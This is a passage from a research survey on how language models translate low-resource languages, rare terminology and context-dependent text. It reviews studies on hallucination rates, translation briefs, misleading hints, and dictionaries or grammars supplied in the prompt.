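These rates are now mainly of historical interest, and little can be inferred from them about language models. The detector for detached output needed access to a system's internal workings, so Guerreiro and colleagues could not run it on ChatGPT. They calculated ChatGPT's hallucination rate only on source sentences they had disturbed, for example with misspellings, and kept only sentences that every system translated reasonably well when undisturbed. The rate was 0.06% for low-resource languages and 0.18% for the middle group. Neither figure measures how often ChatGPT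 invented content when it translated clean sentences in a language it handled poorly. Guerreiro and colleagues also had ChatGPT retranslate clean sentences on which the conventional systems had hallucinated, but there they measured translation quality and repetition, not detached output.

*Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) compared Google Translate and Microsoft Translator with five language models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. It used the same collection of COVID-19 texts, this time with 2,100 test sentences in each of 36 languages. Each language model received a one-line request to translate, with no information about the text.

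Results were worst for Dinka, a language of South Sudan, and Kanuri, spoken around Lake Chad. English translations from both were often unrelated to the source. GPT-5.4 translated a Kanuri sentence about time limits on surveillance as a remark that people have ten fingers and ten toes. In many cases, a model invented translations for all of a language's conversational medical sentences, such as a doctor's questions to a patient.

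Some inventions started from one recognisable word in the source. When translating a Kanuri sentence that said Panama had made face masks compulsory outdoors, Gemini instead wrote about the Panama Papers and how the wealthy hide their assets. This looks like an extreme version of the herbal example, where the model recovers one word and fills in the rest with whatever usually appears with it.

Bansal and colleagues did not calculate a hallucination rate, but their small human evaluation gives a rough indication. Four people compared English output with reference translations and scored each sentence from 1 to 5, where 1 meant incomprehensible or critically wrong. All four scored the same 42 sentences that Gemini translated from Dinka, and they gave between 38% and 60% of them a 1. The share was about 7% for Lingala and for Eritrean Tigrinya, and for Hindi no evaluator gave a 1 to more than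 one sentence in 42. The evaluators did not read the source languages, so they relied only on the references.

How often a model invents content also depends on how often it declines to translate. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to translate 62% of the Dinka sentences into English, sometimes explaining that it had no reliable knowledge of the language. It attempted the other 38%, although its knowledge of Dinka was presumably the same for all of them. Gemini returned nothing for 79% of the sentences to be translated into Kanuri. GPT-5.4-mini attempted enough sentences in every language for Bansal and colleagues to list it as supporting all 36, but "support" can mean only that a model produces output. For example, GPT-5.4-mini translated a Dinka sentence that recommended screening patients with fever as a sentence about lazy, foolish people full of hatred.

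OpenAI's content filters blocked another 34% of GPT-5.4-mini's translations from Dinka. Bansal and colleagues could not tell whether the filters were misfiring or the model had written hateful text.

In languages with somewhat more training text, the inventions were smaller. Gemini repeatedly wrote "frog" for "fever" when it translated from Nigerian Fulfulde. When GPT-5.4 translated from Oromo, it turned a study of pigs, ducks and chickens into one of sheep, donkeys and chickens. These translations are more useful than the ones from Dinka, but they may also be more dangerous. An aid worker would probably reject a health notice about fingers and toes, but could mistake the wrong farm animals for a real finding.

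### Rare words in a well-studied language

Ancient Greek has little text compared with modern languages, but scholars have studied it for centuries and translated much of it. The Galen study by Zainaldin and colleagues shows how a model translates when it handles such a language fairly well but not the vocabulary of a particular text.

The study used ten passages from each of two works by Galen, each passage about 215 words long and the ten spread across the whole work. *On Mixtures* explains Galen's theory of the body's basic qualities in continuous prose, and has two recent English translations. *On the Composition of Drugs according to Kinds* is a recipe book, mostly for plasters to heal wounds, and nobody had translated it into English. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each translated all 20 passages once, which gave 60 translations. The experts who marked the errors did not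 know which model had produced which translation.

| Model | *On Mixtures*: score out of 100 | Critical errors | *Composition of Drugs*: score out of 100 | Critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.3 | 4 | 74.9 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.2 | 0 | 81.2 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.1 | 1 | 83.4 | 15 |
| All three | 95.2 | 5 | 79.9 | 57 |

The 15-point gap between the books comes mostly from two drug passages, the eighth and the tenth, which every model failed. On the eighth, Gemini scored 65.8, Claude 21.8 and GPT-5 zero, with 13 critical errors. On the tenth, Claude scored highest, at 54.2. These two passages contained 40 of the 57 critical errors. Without them, the drug book averages 91.4.

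After Zainaldin and colleagues also set aside the third passage, where GPT-5 did badly, the drug book's average was only 2.1 points below that of *On Mixtures*. But under the rule that one critical error fails a passage, 62% of the remaining translations passed, compared with 87% for *On Mixtures*. With all ten drug passages included, the pass rate was 43%. These pass rates matter more than the averages to a reader who can't check the Greek.

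Nearly all the serious errors involved terminology. Terminology accounted for three quarters of all errors in the drug book, against 44% in *On Mixtures*. Of the 57 critical errors, 20 involved minerals and 15 involved plants. Scholars disagree about some of these substances. Others have an established English name, such as *elelisphakos*, a kind of sage, yet the models mistranslated them or transliterated the Greek without making the meaning clear. The models didn't have these problems with common technical terms such as *krasis* ("mixture").

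Only 9 of the 265 errors in the drug book were additions. The judges in HalloMTBench looked for added facts but not for altered ones, so they would probably have passed most of these translations.

#### How well rarity predicts failure

To test whether rare vocabulary explained the failures, Zainaldin and colleagues compared each passage with a 10-million-word corpus of Ancient Greek, mostly literature. They counted a word as rare if its dictionary form appeared fewer than 50 times in the corpus. On average, 14% of the words were rare in the *On Mixtures* passages and 23.5% in the passages from the drug book. The two failed passages had 41% and 43% rare words, and no other passage had more than 24%.

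Across the ten drug passages, the correlation between the share of rare words and the average score was −.97, where −1 would mean that the score fell in a perfectly straight line as rarity rose. But two of the passages were extreme, and two such passages can produce a strong correlation almost by themselves. When Zainaldin and colleagues left them out, the correlation weakened to −.71 and, with only eight passages left, just missed statistical significance (p = .051). The share of the variation in scores explained by rarity fell from 94% to about half.

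The ranking of the passages gives firmer support because extreme values affect it less. Across all ten passages, those with more rare words generally ranked lower on quality (rank correlation −.88).

A passage with more difficult names gives a model more chances to get one wrong, which explains part of the relationship. It can't explain all of it, because the two failed passages had a little over twice the share of rare words found in the other drug passages but lost nearly eight times as many points. Perhaps a model can work out an occasional unfamiliar ingredient when it recognises most of the recipe, but struggles when every second or third word is unfamiliar. The study did not test this.

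The study by Zainaldin and colleagues also can't establish the share of rare words at which translation begins to fail. They warn about passages in which more than 30% of the words are rare, but none of their passages fell between 24% and 41%. The boundary could be anywhere in that range, or there may be no sharp boundary.

#### Were the good translations memorised?

The models might have done well on *On Mixtures* because its published translations were in their training data. If so, the score of 95.2 would be weak evidence of how well they handle a text that nobody has translated.

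There is some evidence for this. The BLEU score was 49% lower for the drug book than for *On Mixtures*. It was still 47% lower after Zainaldin and colleagues removed the three hardest passages, even though the expert scores were then almost equal. So the translations of *On Mixtures* were closer in wording to their references than equally good translations of the drug book were to theirs. However, *On Mixtures* had two reference translations and the drug book had one, which by itself raises BLEU for *On Mixtures*.

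The evidence against memorisation as the main explanation is stronger. BLEU scores against either published translation ranged from 13 to 36 out of 100, while copying should give more than 50. The models also translated the ordinary passages of the drug book almost as well as *On Mixtures*, although the drug book had no English translation they could have memorised. Their critical errors clustered where the vocabulary was rarest. Some memorised phrasing seems likely, but it probably accounts for no more than a few points of the gap.

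Bansal and colleagues found a similar hint in the COVID-19 texts. Translations of Spanish sentences from public sources such as Wikipedia often scored above 50 BLEU, while translations of the conversational sentences, which were never public, mostly scored in the thirties. This evidence is again suggestive at most, because the two kinds of sentence also differ in style and there were only about a hundred conversational ones.

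### Which texts to distrust, and which results may be out of date

Users can estimate part of the risk before translating a text. The best guide is how much text exists in the language, followed by how many of the words are rare in general writing. Zainaldin and colleagues recommend counting rare words automatically and sending the passages with the most to an expert, which takes little effort and is sensible even without an exact cut-off. The subject of a text is less informative. COVID-19 articles caused no extra hallucinations in 2023, and most of Galen's pharmacology was translated well, so a label such as "medical" covers both safe and very unsafe passages. Quotation marks, capitals and extreme length seem to matter much less, and perhaps only for some models.

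Many of these numbers are probably out of date for newer models. HalloMTBench consists of the failures of four models from 2024 and 2025. Wu and colleagues found that leading models had hallucination rates close to zero on benchmarks built from older systems' failures, and the same may already be true of newer models on HalloMTBench. The average of 0.13% on news comes from a small model that was easy to improve. The models tested on Galen date from 2025 and translated each passage only once. Newer models may well translate the word for sage correctly, but they can't settle which mineral Galen meant where scholars still disagree.

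The crisis study is more recent, but most of its models were small and cheap. Bansal and colleagues also switched off reasoning in both versions of GPT-5.4 to save time and money. The strongest models of 2026 might do considerably better.

Its results also show uneven progress between languages. On chrF++, a version of chrF that counts shared words as well as characters, translation from Ethiopian Tigrinya into English rose from 37 with GPT-4o to 57 with GPT-5.4. For Kanuri, GPT-4o scored 29.6 and GPT-5.4-mini 29.3, excluding sentences that content filters blocked. The smaller model's size is unlikely to explain the lack of improvement on Kanuri, since it did almost as well as GPT-5.4 on Tigrinya. More probably, the newer models were still trained on very little Kanuri.

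## Background information about the text

Someone who wants a more faithful translation can start by telling the model what the text is and what it is about, who is speaking to whom, who will read the translation, and what comes before and after the passage. Professional translators often receive some of these facts in a translation brief, a short statement of the translation's purpose, readers and setting. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025) traces the brief to Christiane Nord, who developed it within skopos theory, which judges a translation by how well it serves its purpose.

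### What background can settle

Suppose a model has to translate "Can you see it from the bank?" into French. "You" can be the familiar *tu* or the polite *vous*. "It" can be *le* or *la*, depending on the gender of the French noun it stands for. "Bank" is *rive* beside a river and *banque* on a high street. The English sentence allows all eight combinations, and a few facts reduce them to one:

| Background in the prompt | French translation |
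|---|---|
| A boy is texting his brother, who is beside a river looking for their boat (*le bateau*) | Tu le vois depuis la rive ? |
| A detective is phoning a bank manager about a stolen car (*la voiture*) | Vous la voyez depuis la banque ? |

Without the background, the model would probably choose the most common combination. The French would read well and could be wrong in three places.

The model has already learned all of these French words, and the background only indicates which ones apply. The background helps less if the boy asks "Can you see the coble from the bank?" and the model has never learned that a coble is a kind of English fishing boat. The background makes a boat more likely than a bird, but it doesn't show which kind of boat, so the model may well write "canoe" or "barge".

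In the earlier example of the herbal, suppose a note that the text is about medicinal plants raises the expectation for the right plant from 0.02 to 0.05 and lowers it for the common one from 0.30 to 0.25. The source evidence favors the right plant by 3 to 1, so the weights are 0.15 and 0.25, and the common plant still has the higher weight. The note also makes the wrong medicinal plants more likely. Background may help a model recover a meaning it partly learned in training, but a meaning it never learned must come from elsewhere, such as a dictionary entry in the prompt.

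### A brief for four editorials

Lai and Li (2026), in *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models*, tested briefs on Spanish-to-Chinese journalism. They took four editorials from the newspaper *El País*, each about 460 to 650 words long, and had GPT-5.2 translate them with four kinds of prompt:

- **Bare request:** translate the text into Simplified Chinese.
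- **Role:** the same task, addressed to an expert news translator who specialises in editorials.
- **Context:** two sentences about the article. For one editorial, they said that it concerned Meta's abuse of its market dominance, against a background of tighter EU regulation, antitrust fines and data privacy.
- **Brief:** the role and the context, plus the readers (Chinese people interested in international affairs) and the purpose (to convey the author's opinion and arguments accurately).

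They wrote each prompt in Chinese, Spanish and English, which produced 48 translations, 12 for each kind of prompt. Two professional translators marked the errors separately and then resolved their disagreements. The scoring used a variant of MQM that starts from 10 and deducts 0.1 for a minor error, 0.3 for a medium one and 0.5 for a major one. It had no critical severity level.

| Prompt | Expert score | Awkward style | Unidiomatic style | Mistranslations | All errors | BLEU |
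|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 7.84 | 38 | 38 | 0 | 95 | 48.80 |
| Role | 8.35 | 29 | 40 | 3 | 89 | 48.28 |
| Context | 8.30 | 22 | 41 | 3 | 84 | 48.37 |
| Brief | 8.66 | 19 | 40 | 3 | 78 | 46.59 |

The brief made the Chinese read better. It halved the number of awkward phrases and cut major style errors from 2.0 per translation to 0.5. The number of grammatical phrases that a Chinese writer would not use stayed at about 40 whatever the prompt. The language of the prompt made almost no difference, with average scores between 8.20 and 8.33.

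The brief produced better style than the bare request in all 12 comparisons, each of which kept the editorial and prompt language the same. Lai and Li report this difference as statistically significant (p = .0045 after correction), but the comparisons use the same four editorials three times each, so they are not independent. If we count each editorial once, even an improvement in all four gives p = .125. The improvement in style is probably real, but the sample is very small.

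BLEU ranked the four prompts in the reverse order, as did BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar the words of two texts are. Lai and Li attribute this to the single reference translation, because a brief moves the output towards a different style. The error counts fit this explanation, since mistranslations can't account for the brief's low score. The context prompt produced as many mistranslations as the brief but scored only 0.4 BLEU below the bare request, while the brief scored 2.2 below.

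### What nine mistranslations can show

The mistranslations are more worrying because all nine came from the richer prompts. If nine unrelated errors fell at random among the 48 translations, there would be about an 8% chance that none fell among the 12 from the bare request. That is at best weak evidence that richer prompts cause mistranslations, and the errors may well be related. Each richer prompt existed in three languages and produced exactly three mistranslations, so one difficult phrase that went wrong every time would give the same counts. The grammar errors show a similar pattern, with exactly three for every prompt, including the bare request. The nine mistranslations may therefore come from only one or two passages.

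The cause is also hard to determine from these results. The role prompt gave no facts about the particular article, yet its output had as many mistranslations as that of the other two prompts, so background facts are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The nine errors show that a translation can score higher without being more accurate. Even if all three of the brief's mistranslations were major, they would lower its average score by only 0.125 points, compared with a total gain of 0.82. Better style would outweigh a small loss of accuracy in the score.

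The study can't show whether background information reduces hallucination, because the bare request produced no mistranslations that background could have removed. Spanish and Chinese have plenty of training text, and newspaper editorials contain few words that would be rare in GPT-5.2's training data. A useful test would need texts, such as Galen's recipes, in which the model invents content when it has no background.

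### Briefs in other languages and kinds of text

Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026), in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, tested briefs on a much larger scale, translating from English into more than 50 languages. In their most detailed test, models translated 504 sentences into French, Indonesian, Ukrainian, Khmer and Javanese. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, gave each translation two scores from 0 to 100, one for how well it preserved the meaning and one for how well it suited the purpose in the brief. With open models of 12 billion parameters or more, briefs raised the purpose score by 10.2 points on average and the meaning score by 2.6.

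The gains depended heavily on the kind of text. For English-to-French translation on a second set of texts, a brief raised the meaning score by 11.6 points for social media posts but lowered it by 1.5 for news. Posts are often short and leave out who is talking and why, which news reports usually include. The improvement in the *El País* editorials is therefore somewhat surprising, but editorials have a more distinctive style than news reports, and the human experts may have noticed awkward Chinese that a model would accept.

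Merx and colleagues also found that most of the benefit came from facts, such as "this is a conversation between friends", and less from instructions, such as "use an informal tone". As in the Spanish-Chinese study, scores on metrics that rely on a reference got worse despite this benefit. The chrF++ scores fell by 4 to 11 points when the prompt contained a brief.

### What comes before and after

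The surrounding text can do some of the work of a brief, and it contains details that no short description would include. An early demonstration came from Karpinska and Iyyer (2023), in *Large language models effectively leverage document-level context for literary translation*. They had GPT-3.5 translate 180 paragraphs from recent novels, in 18 language pairs, and hired translators to mark the errors. The model translated every paragraph in three ways, each time with example translations in the prompt:

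| Errors marked | Each sentence alone | One sentence at a time, with the paragraph in view | Whole paragraph at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 633 | 462 | 483 |
| Grammar | 156 | 113 | 105 |
| Inconsistent wording | 31 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong formality (Japanese only) | 25 | 13 | 7 |
| Left untranslated | 51 | 72 | 59 |

In one Japanese passage, the narrator, a shop assistant, watches a customer's eyes move to the fast food and stops her finger. Japanese often leaves out the subject of a verb, and the model, given only that sentence, wrote that the customer stopped his finger. When given the whole paragraph, it correctly wrote "I". In a Russian novel, the narrator says he was in good form. The Russian word for "form" can also mean "uniform", and the sentence-by-sentence translation described him as wearing one.

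The whole reduction in mistranslations came from showing the model the paragraph, since translating the paragraph all at once was no better than translating each sentence with the paragraph in view. But more than 450 mistranslations remained, because context corrects only errors caused by missing context. Whole-paragraph translation also left out content more often. GPT-3.5 is now obsolete and the totals are a poor guide to current models, but the reason for the improvement still applies: a model can't choose the right pronoun if the prompt doesn't show whom it refers to.

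#### Which sentences need their document

Many sentences need very little context. In *Discourse Dependency*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) devised a score for how far back in a document the people and things in a sentence were introduced. In their example, John arrives looking tired, a manager greets him, John smiles, and the fifth sentence is "She offered him coffee." "She" refers to the manager, introduced two sentences earlier, and "him" refers to John, introduced four sentences earlier, so the sentence scores 4.

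This score sometimes overstates the need for context. John is also in the previous sentence, so a translator would have to go back only two sentences to understand both pronouns. A name that recurs throughout a novel gets a high score even where the sentence is clear by itself. The score also doesn't account for later sentences. A translator working into German has to choose between a male and a female word for "manager" in the third sentence, and only the "she" in the fifth shows which is right.

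Even so, the score differs between kinds of text in a believable way. In a widely used set of test documents, literature averaged 53, news 10 and social media 4. Only a quarter of the segments scored 15 or more. A test on ordinary news therefore tends to underestimate how much the surrounding text matters.

Kim and colleagues then had six models revise draft translations from English into Korean, with different amounts of context, and asked people to rank the results. The raters generally preferred revisions made with the five preceding segments to those made with the entire document, so current models evidently don't make full use of distant context even when the prompt contains it. For segments that scored below 15, the revisions made with five preceding segments ranked about as high as a professional's. For segments that scored 15 or above, the raters ranked the professional's version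 higher in 60% of cases, while XCOMET, a metric related to COMET, showed no difference.

The raters preferred revisions based on the five preceding segments to those based on a summary of the document's genre, the relationships between its characters and its level of formality. Merx and colleagues found the opposite with Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. Adding the raw paragraph lowered its meaning score by 3.1 points, whereas a short brief that the model wrote from the same paragraph raised that score by 0.8 and the purpose score by 6.5. The studies differ in their languages, tasks and judges, but their results could both be explained if a brief conveys tone well, such as that two friends are joking, while only the earlier sentences show who a pronoun refers to, such as that "she" is the manager. Newer models may also not be harmed by raw paragraphs, since Gemma-4-31B gained slightly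 from them.

#### How much to translate at once

Giving a model a long text to read is different from asking it to translate one. In *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested long translation with seven open models and one Chinese novel, which they divided into pieces of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They matched the sentences of the translation with those of the source and counted the unmatched sentences on either side, which are mostly omissions and additions.

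For most models, quality fell sharply at 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, largely because of unmatched sentences. At 4,000 tokens, EuroLLM-9B summarised the text in English instead of translating it. Qwen2.5-72B was the exception, improving slightly as the pieces grew to 4,000 tokens. All seven models date from 2024, and the strongest current ones can probably handle much longer pieces. It is still sensible to give the model plenty of surrounding text but have it translate only a few pages at a time, and then to check that every paragraph has a counterpart.

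### Errors that background adds

A small model can fail to follow the instruction to translate when its prompt gets longer. Merx and colleagues found that adding a brief raised Gemma-3-4B's failure rate from 7.0% to 45.5% of sentences when translating into Javanese. When it failed, it usually wrote in Indonesian or answered a question instead of translating it. The 12- and 27-billion-parameter models failed on fewer than 0.6% of sentences with or without a brief. Further training on translations from the 27-billion-parameter model cut the small model's failure rate to 4.0%.

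#### Details carried into the translation

Facts in the background information can end up in the translation. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that putting a sentence in the prompt makes that sentence more probable in the output, whether or not it is true. On one set of factual questions, false statements in the prompt cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 79.4% to 22.4%, and even true statements lowered accuracy. The same tendency would explain how a detail moves from the background information into a translation, though those tests did not involve translation.

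The description of the Meta editorial, for instance, mentioned antitrust fines. If a sentence in the editorial contained only "the fine", a model might translate it as "the antitrust fine". Such an addition is easy to miss because a checker who has read the description expects it.

#### Implicit meaning made explicit

Background information also gives a model more material for explicitation, which means stating in the translation what the source text leaves implicit. In *PETra* (2025), a collection of 3,000 annotated sentence pairs, for example, translators add titles and short descriptions. But background information doesn't always make clear which additions are appropriate.

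Merx and colleagues give an example in which the source is "I am glad that you agree" and the brief describes it as a sarcastic message between two friends. The French used the formal *vous* without the brief, but with it the model wrote "Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement." The brief should lead to the change to *tu*. But *finalement* ("in the end") suggests that the friend took some persuading, which the English doesn't say. This is a reasonable way to convey sarcasm in a chat, but it would be an invented claim about what happened if the message were translated as evidence for a court.

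Vasileva and Sim had a similar difficulty with an Italian translation of "we're keeping our fingers crossed" that added "and we hope". They could not decide whether this was an unsupported addition or just the natural way to say it in Italian.

#### Irrelevant background

Background information about the wrong text should ideally have no effect on a translation. Mohammed and Niculae (2024), in *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems*, compared translations made with correct and random context to measure how much a system uses context. *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?* (2024) applied the idea to language models, replacing the preceding sentences with ones from another document or with random tokens. To test pronouns, it replaced the noun a pronoun referred to with one of a different gender.

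According to *Beyond the Sentence* (2025), a survey of this research, wrong context has a clearer effect on tests of specific choices, such as pronouns, than on general quality scores. A quality score that stays steady when the context is wrong is therefore not necessarily a good sign. The model may have recognised that the context was irrelevant, or it may make little use of context, in which case it would ignore correct facts too.

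Background can also be true but not apply to the text being translated, such as a note about an earlier edition of the same book. *MisleadQA* (2026) tested something similar with questions that six models could answer correctly without help. True statements that did not apply to the question led the models to a particular wrong answer 29% of the time. One older model, OLMo-2-13B, raised this average a lot, and the other five ranged from 16% to 26%. False statements that seemed to apply misled the models 75% of the time.

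#### False background believed

The clearest evidence from translation concerns idioms. In *Exposing the Cracks*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) had models translate sentences containing an idiom, 200 for each of ten language pairs, with a hint about the idiom's meaning. Some hints were correct and others gave the opposite meaning. A language model then scored how well each translation conveyed the idiom, from 0 (the opposite meaning) to 3 (the full meaning). Its scores agreed closely with those of three linguists.

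| Model and languages | No hint | Correct hint | Opposite hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, Hindi to English | 1.6 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Japanese to English | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, French to English | 2.4 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, average of ten pairs | 1.4 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning, average of ten pairs | 1.5 | 2.3 | 0.4 |

Correct hints helped most where the model had the least knowledge. In French, where Claude already understood most of the idioms, a correct hint added 0.3 points and a false one removed 1.2. A user who isn't sure of a fact may therefore do better to leave it out when the model handles the language well. The choice is harder for low-resource languages, because a correct hint helps more there, but models are also more likely to follow hints and have less knowledge to check them against.

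The smaller model was more likely to follow false hints when it reasoned before answering. For example, one sentence contained the French idiom *avoir la chair de poule*, "to have goosebumps", and the hint said that it meant "to feel indifferent". In its reasoning, the model identified the conflict, concluded that the user had told it to use the hint, and wrote "I feel indifferent, Andie." The experiment therefore tests whether a model follows instructions as well as whether it treats the hint as true. A model might follow false hints less often if the prompt included a warning that the background could be wrong. Such a warning would be a form of written guideline, which this report discusses later.

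The model's confidence does not help detect these errors. Sun and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B was more confident in its translation of the idiom when given an opposite hint than when given no hint, although the translation was worse.

They also trained this model on examples with false hints and correct translations. For French, its score rose from 0.7 to 1.8 with opposite hints but fell from 2.5 to 2.2 with correct ones. For Hindi, it rose from 0.3 to 0.8 with opposite hints and fell from 2.1 to 1.7 with correct ones. The training made the model rely less on hints in general, so it also lost some of the benefit of the correct ones.

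## Dictionaries and grammar books in the prompt

A dictionary entry can give a model the meaning of a word it never learned, which background information can't, and a grammar can explain how the words in a sentence fit together. Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, also known as Machine Translation from One Book. They used Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua with almost no written text that a model could have learned from. They gave language models material from a 500-page grammar, a word list and about 400 pairs of translated sentences. The best model scores were 44.7 chrF into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A human who learned Kalamang from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

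The result raised hopes for many other languages. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2025) note in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* that more than half of the world's languages have both a dictionary and a grammar, while most have very little translated text. But they also criticize the benchmark because it has only 50 short, easy test sentences in each direction, and because the human, who was not a fluent speaker, may have learned from the test sentences.

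### Explanations or example sentences

A grammar book explains a rule and then illustrates it with translated sentences, and a model could learn from either. Aycock and colleagues therefore split the Kalamang book in two. One part held the example sentences and word pairs, less than a fifth of the text, and the other held the explanations. They gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, and scored the translations with chrF++:

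| In the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| No information about Kalamang | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Example sentences and word pairs only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples alone did as well as the whole book for translation into English. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher, which Aycock and colleagues attribute to it containing more of the words in the test sentences. Across all their prompts, scores were about 3.7 points higher into Kalamang and 3.1 points higher into English for each additional 10% of the test vocabulary that the prompt contained. The explanations alone did much better than an empty prompt, probably because they also contain Kalamang words.

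The case against the book's explanations is weaker for translation into Kalamang. With the word list and the 400 extra sentence pairs already in the prompt, using the whole book instead of just its example sentences raised the score from 40.7 to 43.7. Some of that gain may come from the book's glosses, which label each part of a word with its meaning or grammatical role. In a separate comparison, adding glosses to the example sentences raised the score from 26.6 to 33.7. But a gloss such as "fish-OBJECT" contains grammatical information, so the experiment doesn't completely separate the effect of grammar from that of examples.

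The results were similar for two languages that Gemini could already translate to some extent. A grammar book made almost no difference for Nepali. For Guarani, it lowered the score from 26.6 to 22.2 for translation into Guarani and from 41.3 to 38.7 for translation into English. The book's examples alone changed the Guarani scores by less than a point.

Gemini did make some use of grammar in a different task, which was to choose between a real Kalamang sentence and the same words in random order. It was right 54% of the time without help, 62% with the explanations and 80% with the examples. Accuracy rose to 83% when the examples were combined with a long list of grammatical features of Kalamang and English, such as word order. A model can therefore learn something about a language's structure from the prompt without translating any better.

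### From a word to its entry

In many studies, a program breaks the sentence into parts and adds only the dictionary entries for its words to the prompt, instead of a whole book. Pei, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* for Manchu, a critically endangered language that was an official language of China's last imperial dynasty.

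Manchu builds words by adding suffixes to a stem. The program removes suffixes from a word until what remains matches a stem in the dictionary. It then adds to the prompt the dictionary entry for the stem, with all its senses, and an explanation of each suffix. The model has to choose the sense that fits. For example, *tere* can mean "that", as a single word, or "sitting", as the stem *te* ("sit") with the suffix *-re*. The program can't determine which is right, so it includes both.

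Court and Elsner (2024), in *Shortcomings of LLMs for Low-Resource Translation*, show how each of these steps can fail. They translated 50 sentences from Southern Quechua, spoken in Peru, into Spanish:

- **Splitting:** *Runasimi* is the speakers' own name for their language. The program split it into *runa* ("people") and *simi* ("mouth") and returned only those meanings. 
- **Lookup:** The verb *yanuy* ("to cook") has no entry of its own. The dictionary mentions it only as a regional variant under another verb, *wayk'uy*, so the program missed it.
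- **Choosing a sense:** The suffix *-y* can mean "my", turn a verb into a command or mark an infinitive. The program returned all of these, and some irrelevant grammar passages as well.

Court and Elsner then corrected the prompts by hand, using only the same dictionary and grammar. They scored the translations with BLEURT, a neural metric that, like COMET, predicts human ratings. Correcting the dictionary entries raised the score from 0.44 to 0.56 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.61 to 0.66 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. This is about the most that better lookup could achieve, because the corrections also removed the wrong senses. Correcting the grammar passages changed the score by no more than 0.02 for any of the four models, so bad lookup is probably not the main reason that grammar passages helped so little.

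#### What each kind of help added for Manchu

Pei and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 337 Manchu sentences, adding one kind of help at a time. They used BLEU, chrF and SBERT, which compares the overall meaning of a translation with that of the reference:

| In the prompt | BLEU | chrF | SBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence only | 3.4 | 21.9 | 34.2 |
| Words split into parts | 3.1 | 21.7 | 33.5 |
| + dictionary entries for the words | 7.4 | 31.8 | 58.9 |
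| + entries for suffixes and common phrases | 7.6 | 32.7 | 61.1 |
| + ten similar example translations | 8.8 | 33.7 | 61.4 |
| + relevant grammar passages with examples | 8.9 | 33.8 | 60.4 |
| + instructions to analyse the sentence first | 8.5 | 33.4 | 59.0 |

Most of the improvement came from the dictionary. Similar example translations added a little more, while ten random ones hardly helped. The grammar passages made almost no difference, and asking the model to analyse the grammar before translating made the translations slightly worse, because the analysis often contained mistakes.

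Manchu grammar may still be useful to a model, because Pei and colleagues added the grammar passages to a prompt that already explained the suffixes and contained similar sentences. The suffix entries are already a kind of grammar, so the grammar passages had less to contribute.

The BLEU scores are low partly because the translations use different wording from the references. One translation, "From this point forward, wild animals are abundant", scored only 5 BLEU against the reference "From there onwards beasts were plentiful", although the main difference in meaning is the tense.

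### Languages in cipher

GPT-4o may have seen some Manchu in training, in which case part of its score would not come from the prompt. To rule this out, Pei and colleagues enciphered the language by replacing each vowel with the next vowel in the alphabet and each consonant with the next consonant, so that *amban* became *encep*. They also enciphered the Manchu in the dictionary entries and example translations, but left the English unchanged. The enciphered language has the same grammar as Manchu and an equally complete dictionary, but a model can't recognise its words.

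Most models scored only slightly lower on the enciphered text, so they were mainly using the prompt. The drop was larger for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that also scored best on ordinary Manchu. Pei and colleagues suspect that its Chinese training data included more Manchu.

But a model might decode such a simple cipher and then use what it knows. In *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025) point out that some language models can read text in which each letter stands for another. They therefore designed a harder cipher that replaced some letters with single letters and others with pairs, and they used a new key for each of 1,400 test items. For some of the items, they also reversed the order of the letters.

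The languages they enciphered were French and Latin. This gave them languages that no model had seen, but with real grammar that they could describe accurately. They wrote a grammar and a dictionary for each and always put the right dictionary entries in the prompt. They then compared three prompts for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and counted a translation as correct only if it matched the reference almost exactly. These are the averages when the model reasoned before answering:

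| In the prompt | Into the enciphered language | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary entries | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| + the grammar's example sentences | 1.8% | 22.8% |
| + the grammar passages, including those examples | 9.5% | 32.4% |

The explanations clearly helped here, especially with simple rules. For plural nouns, accuracy when translating into the enciphered language was 15% with the examples and 66% with the full grammar passages. But accuracy fell quickly as the rules became harder. It was 31% when a masculine adjective was added to the noun, 3% when the adjective was feminine and the model first had to derive it from the masculine form in the dictionary, and zero on the most complex sentences.

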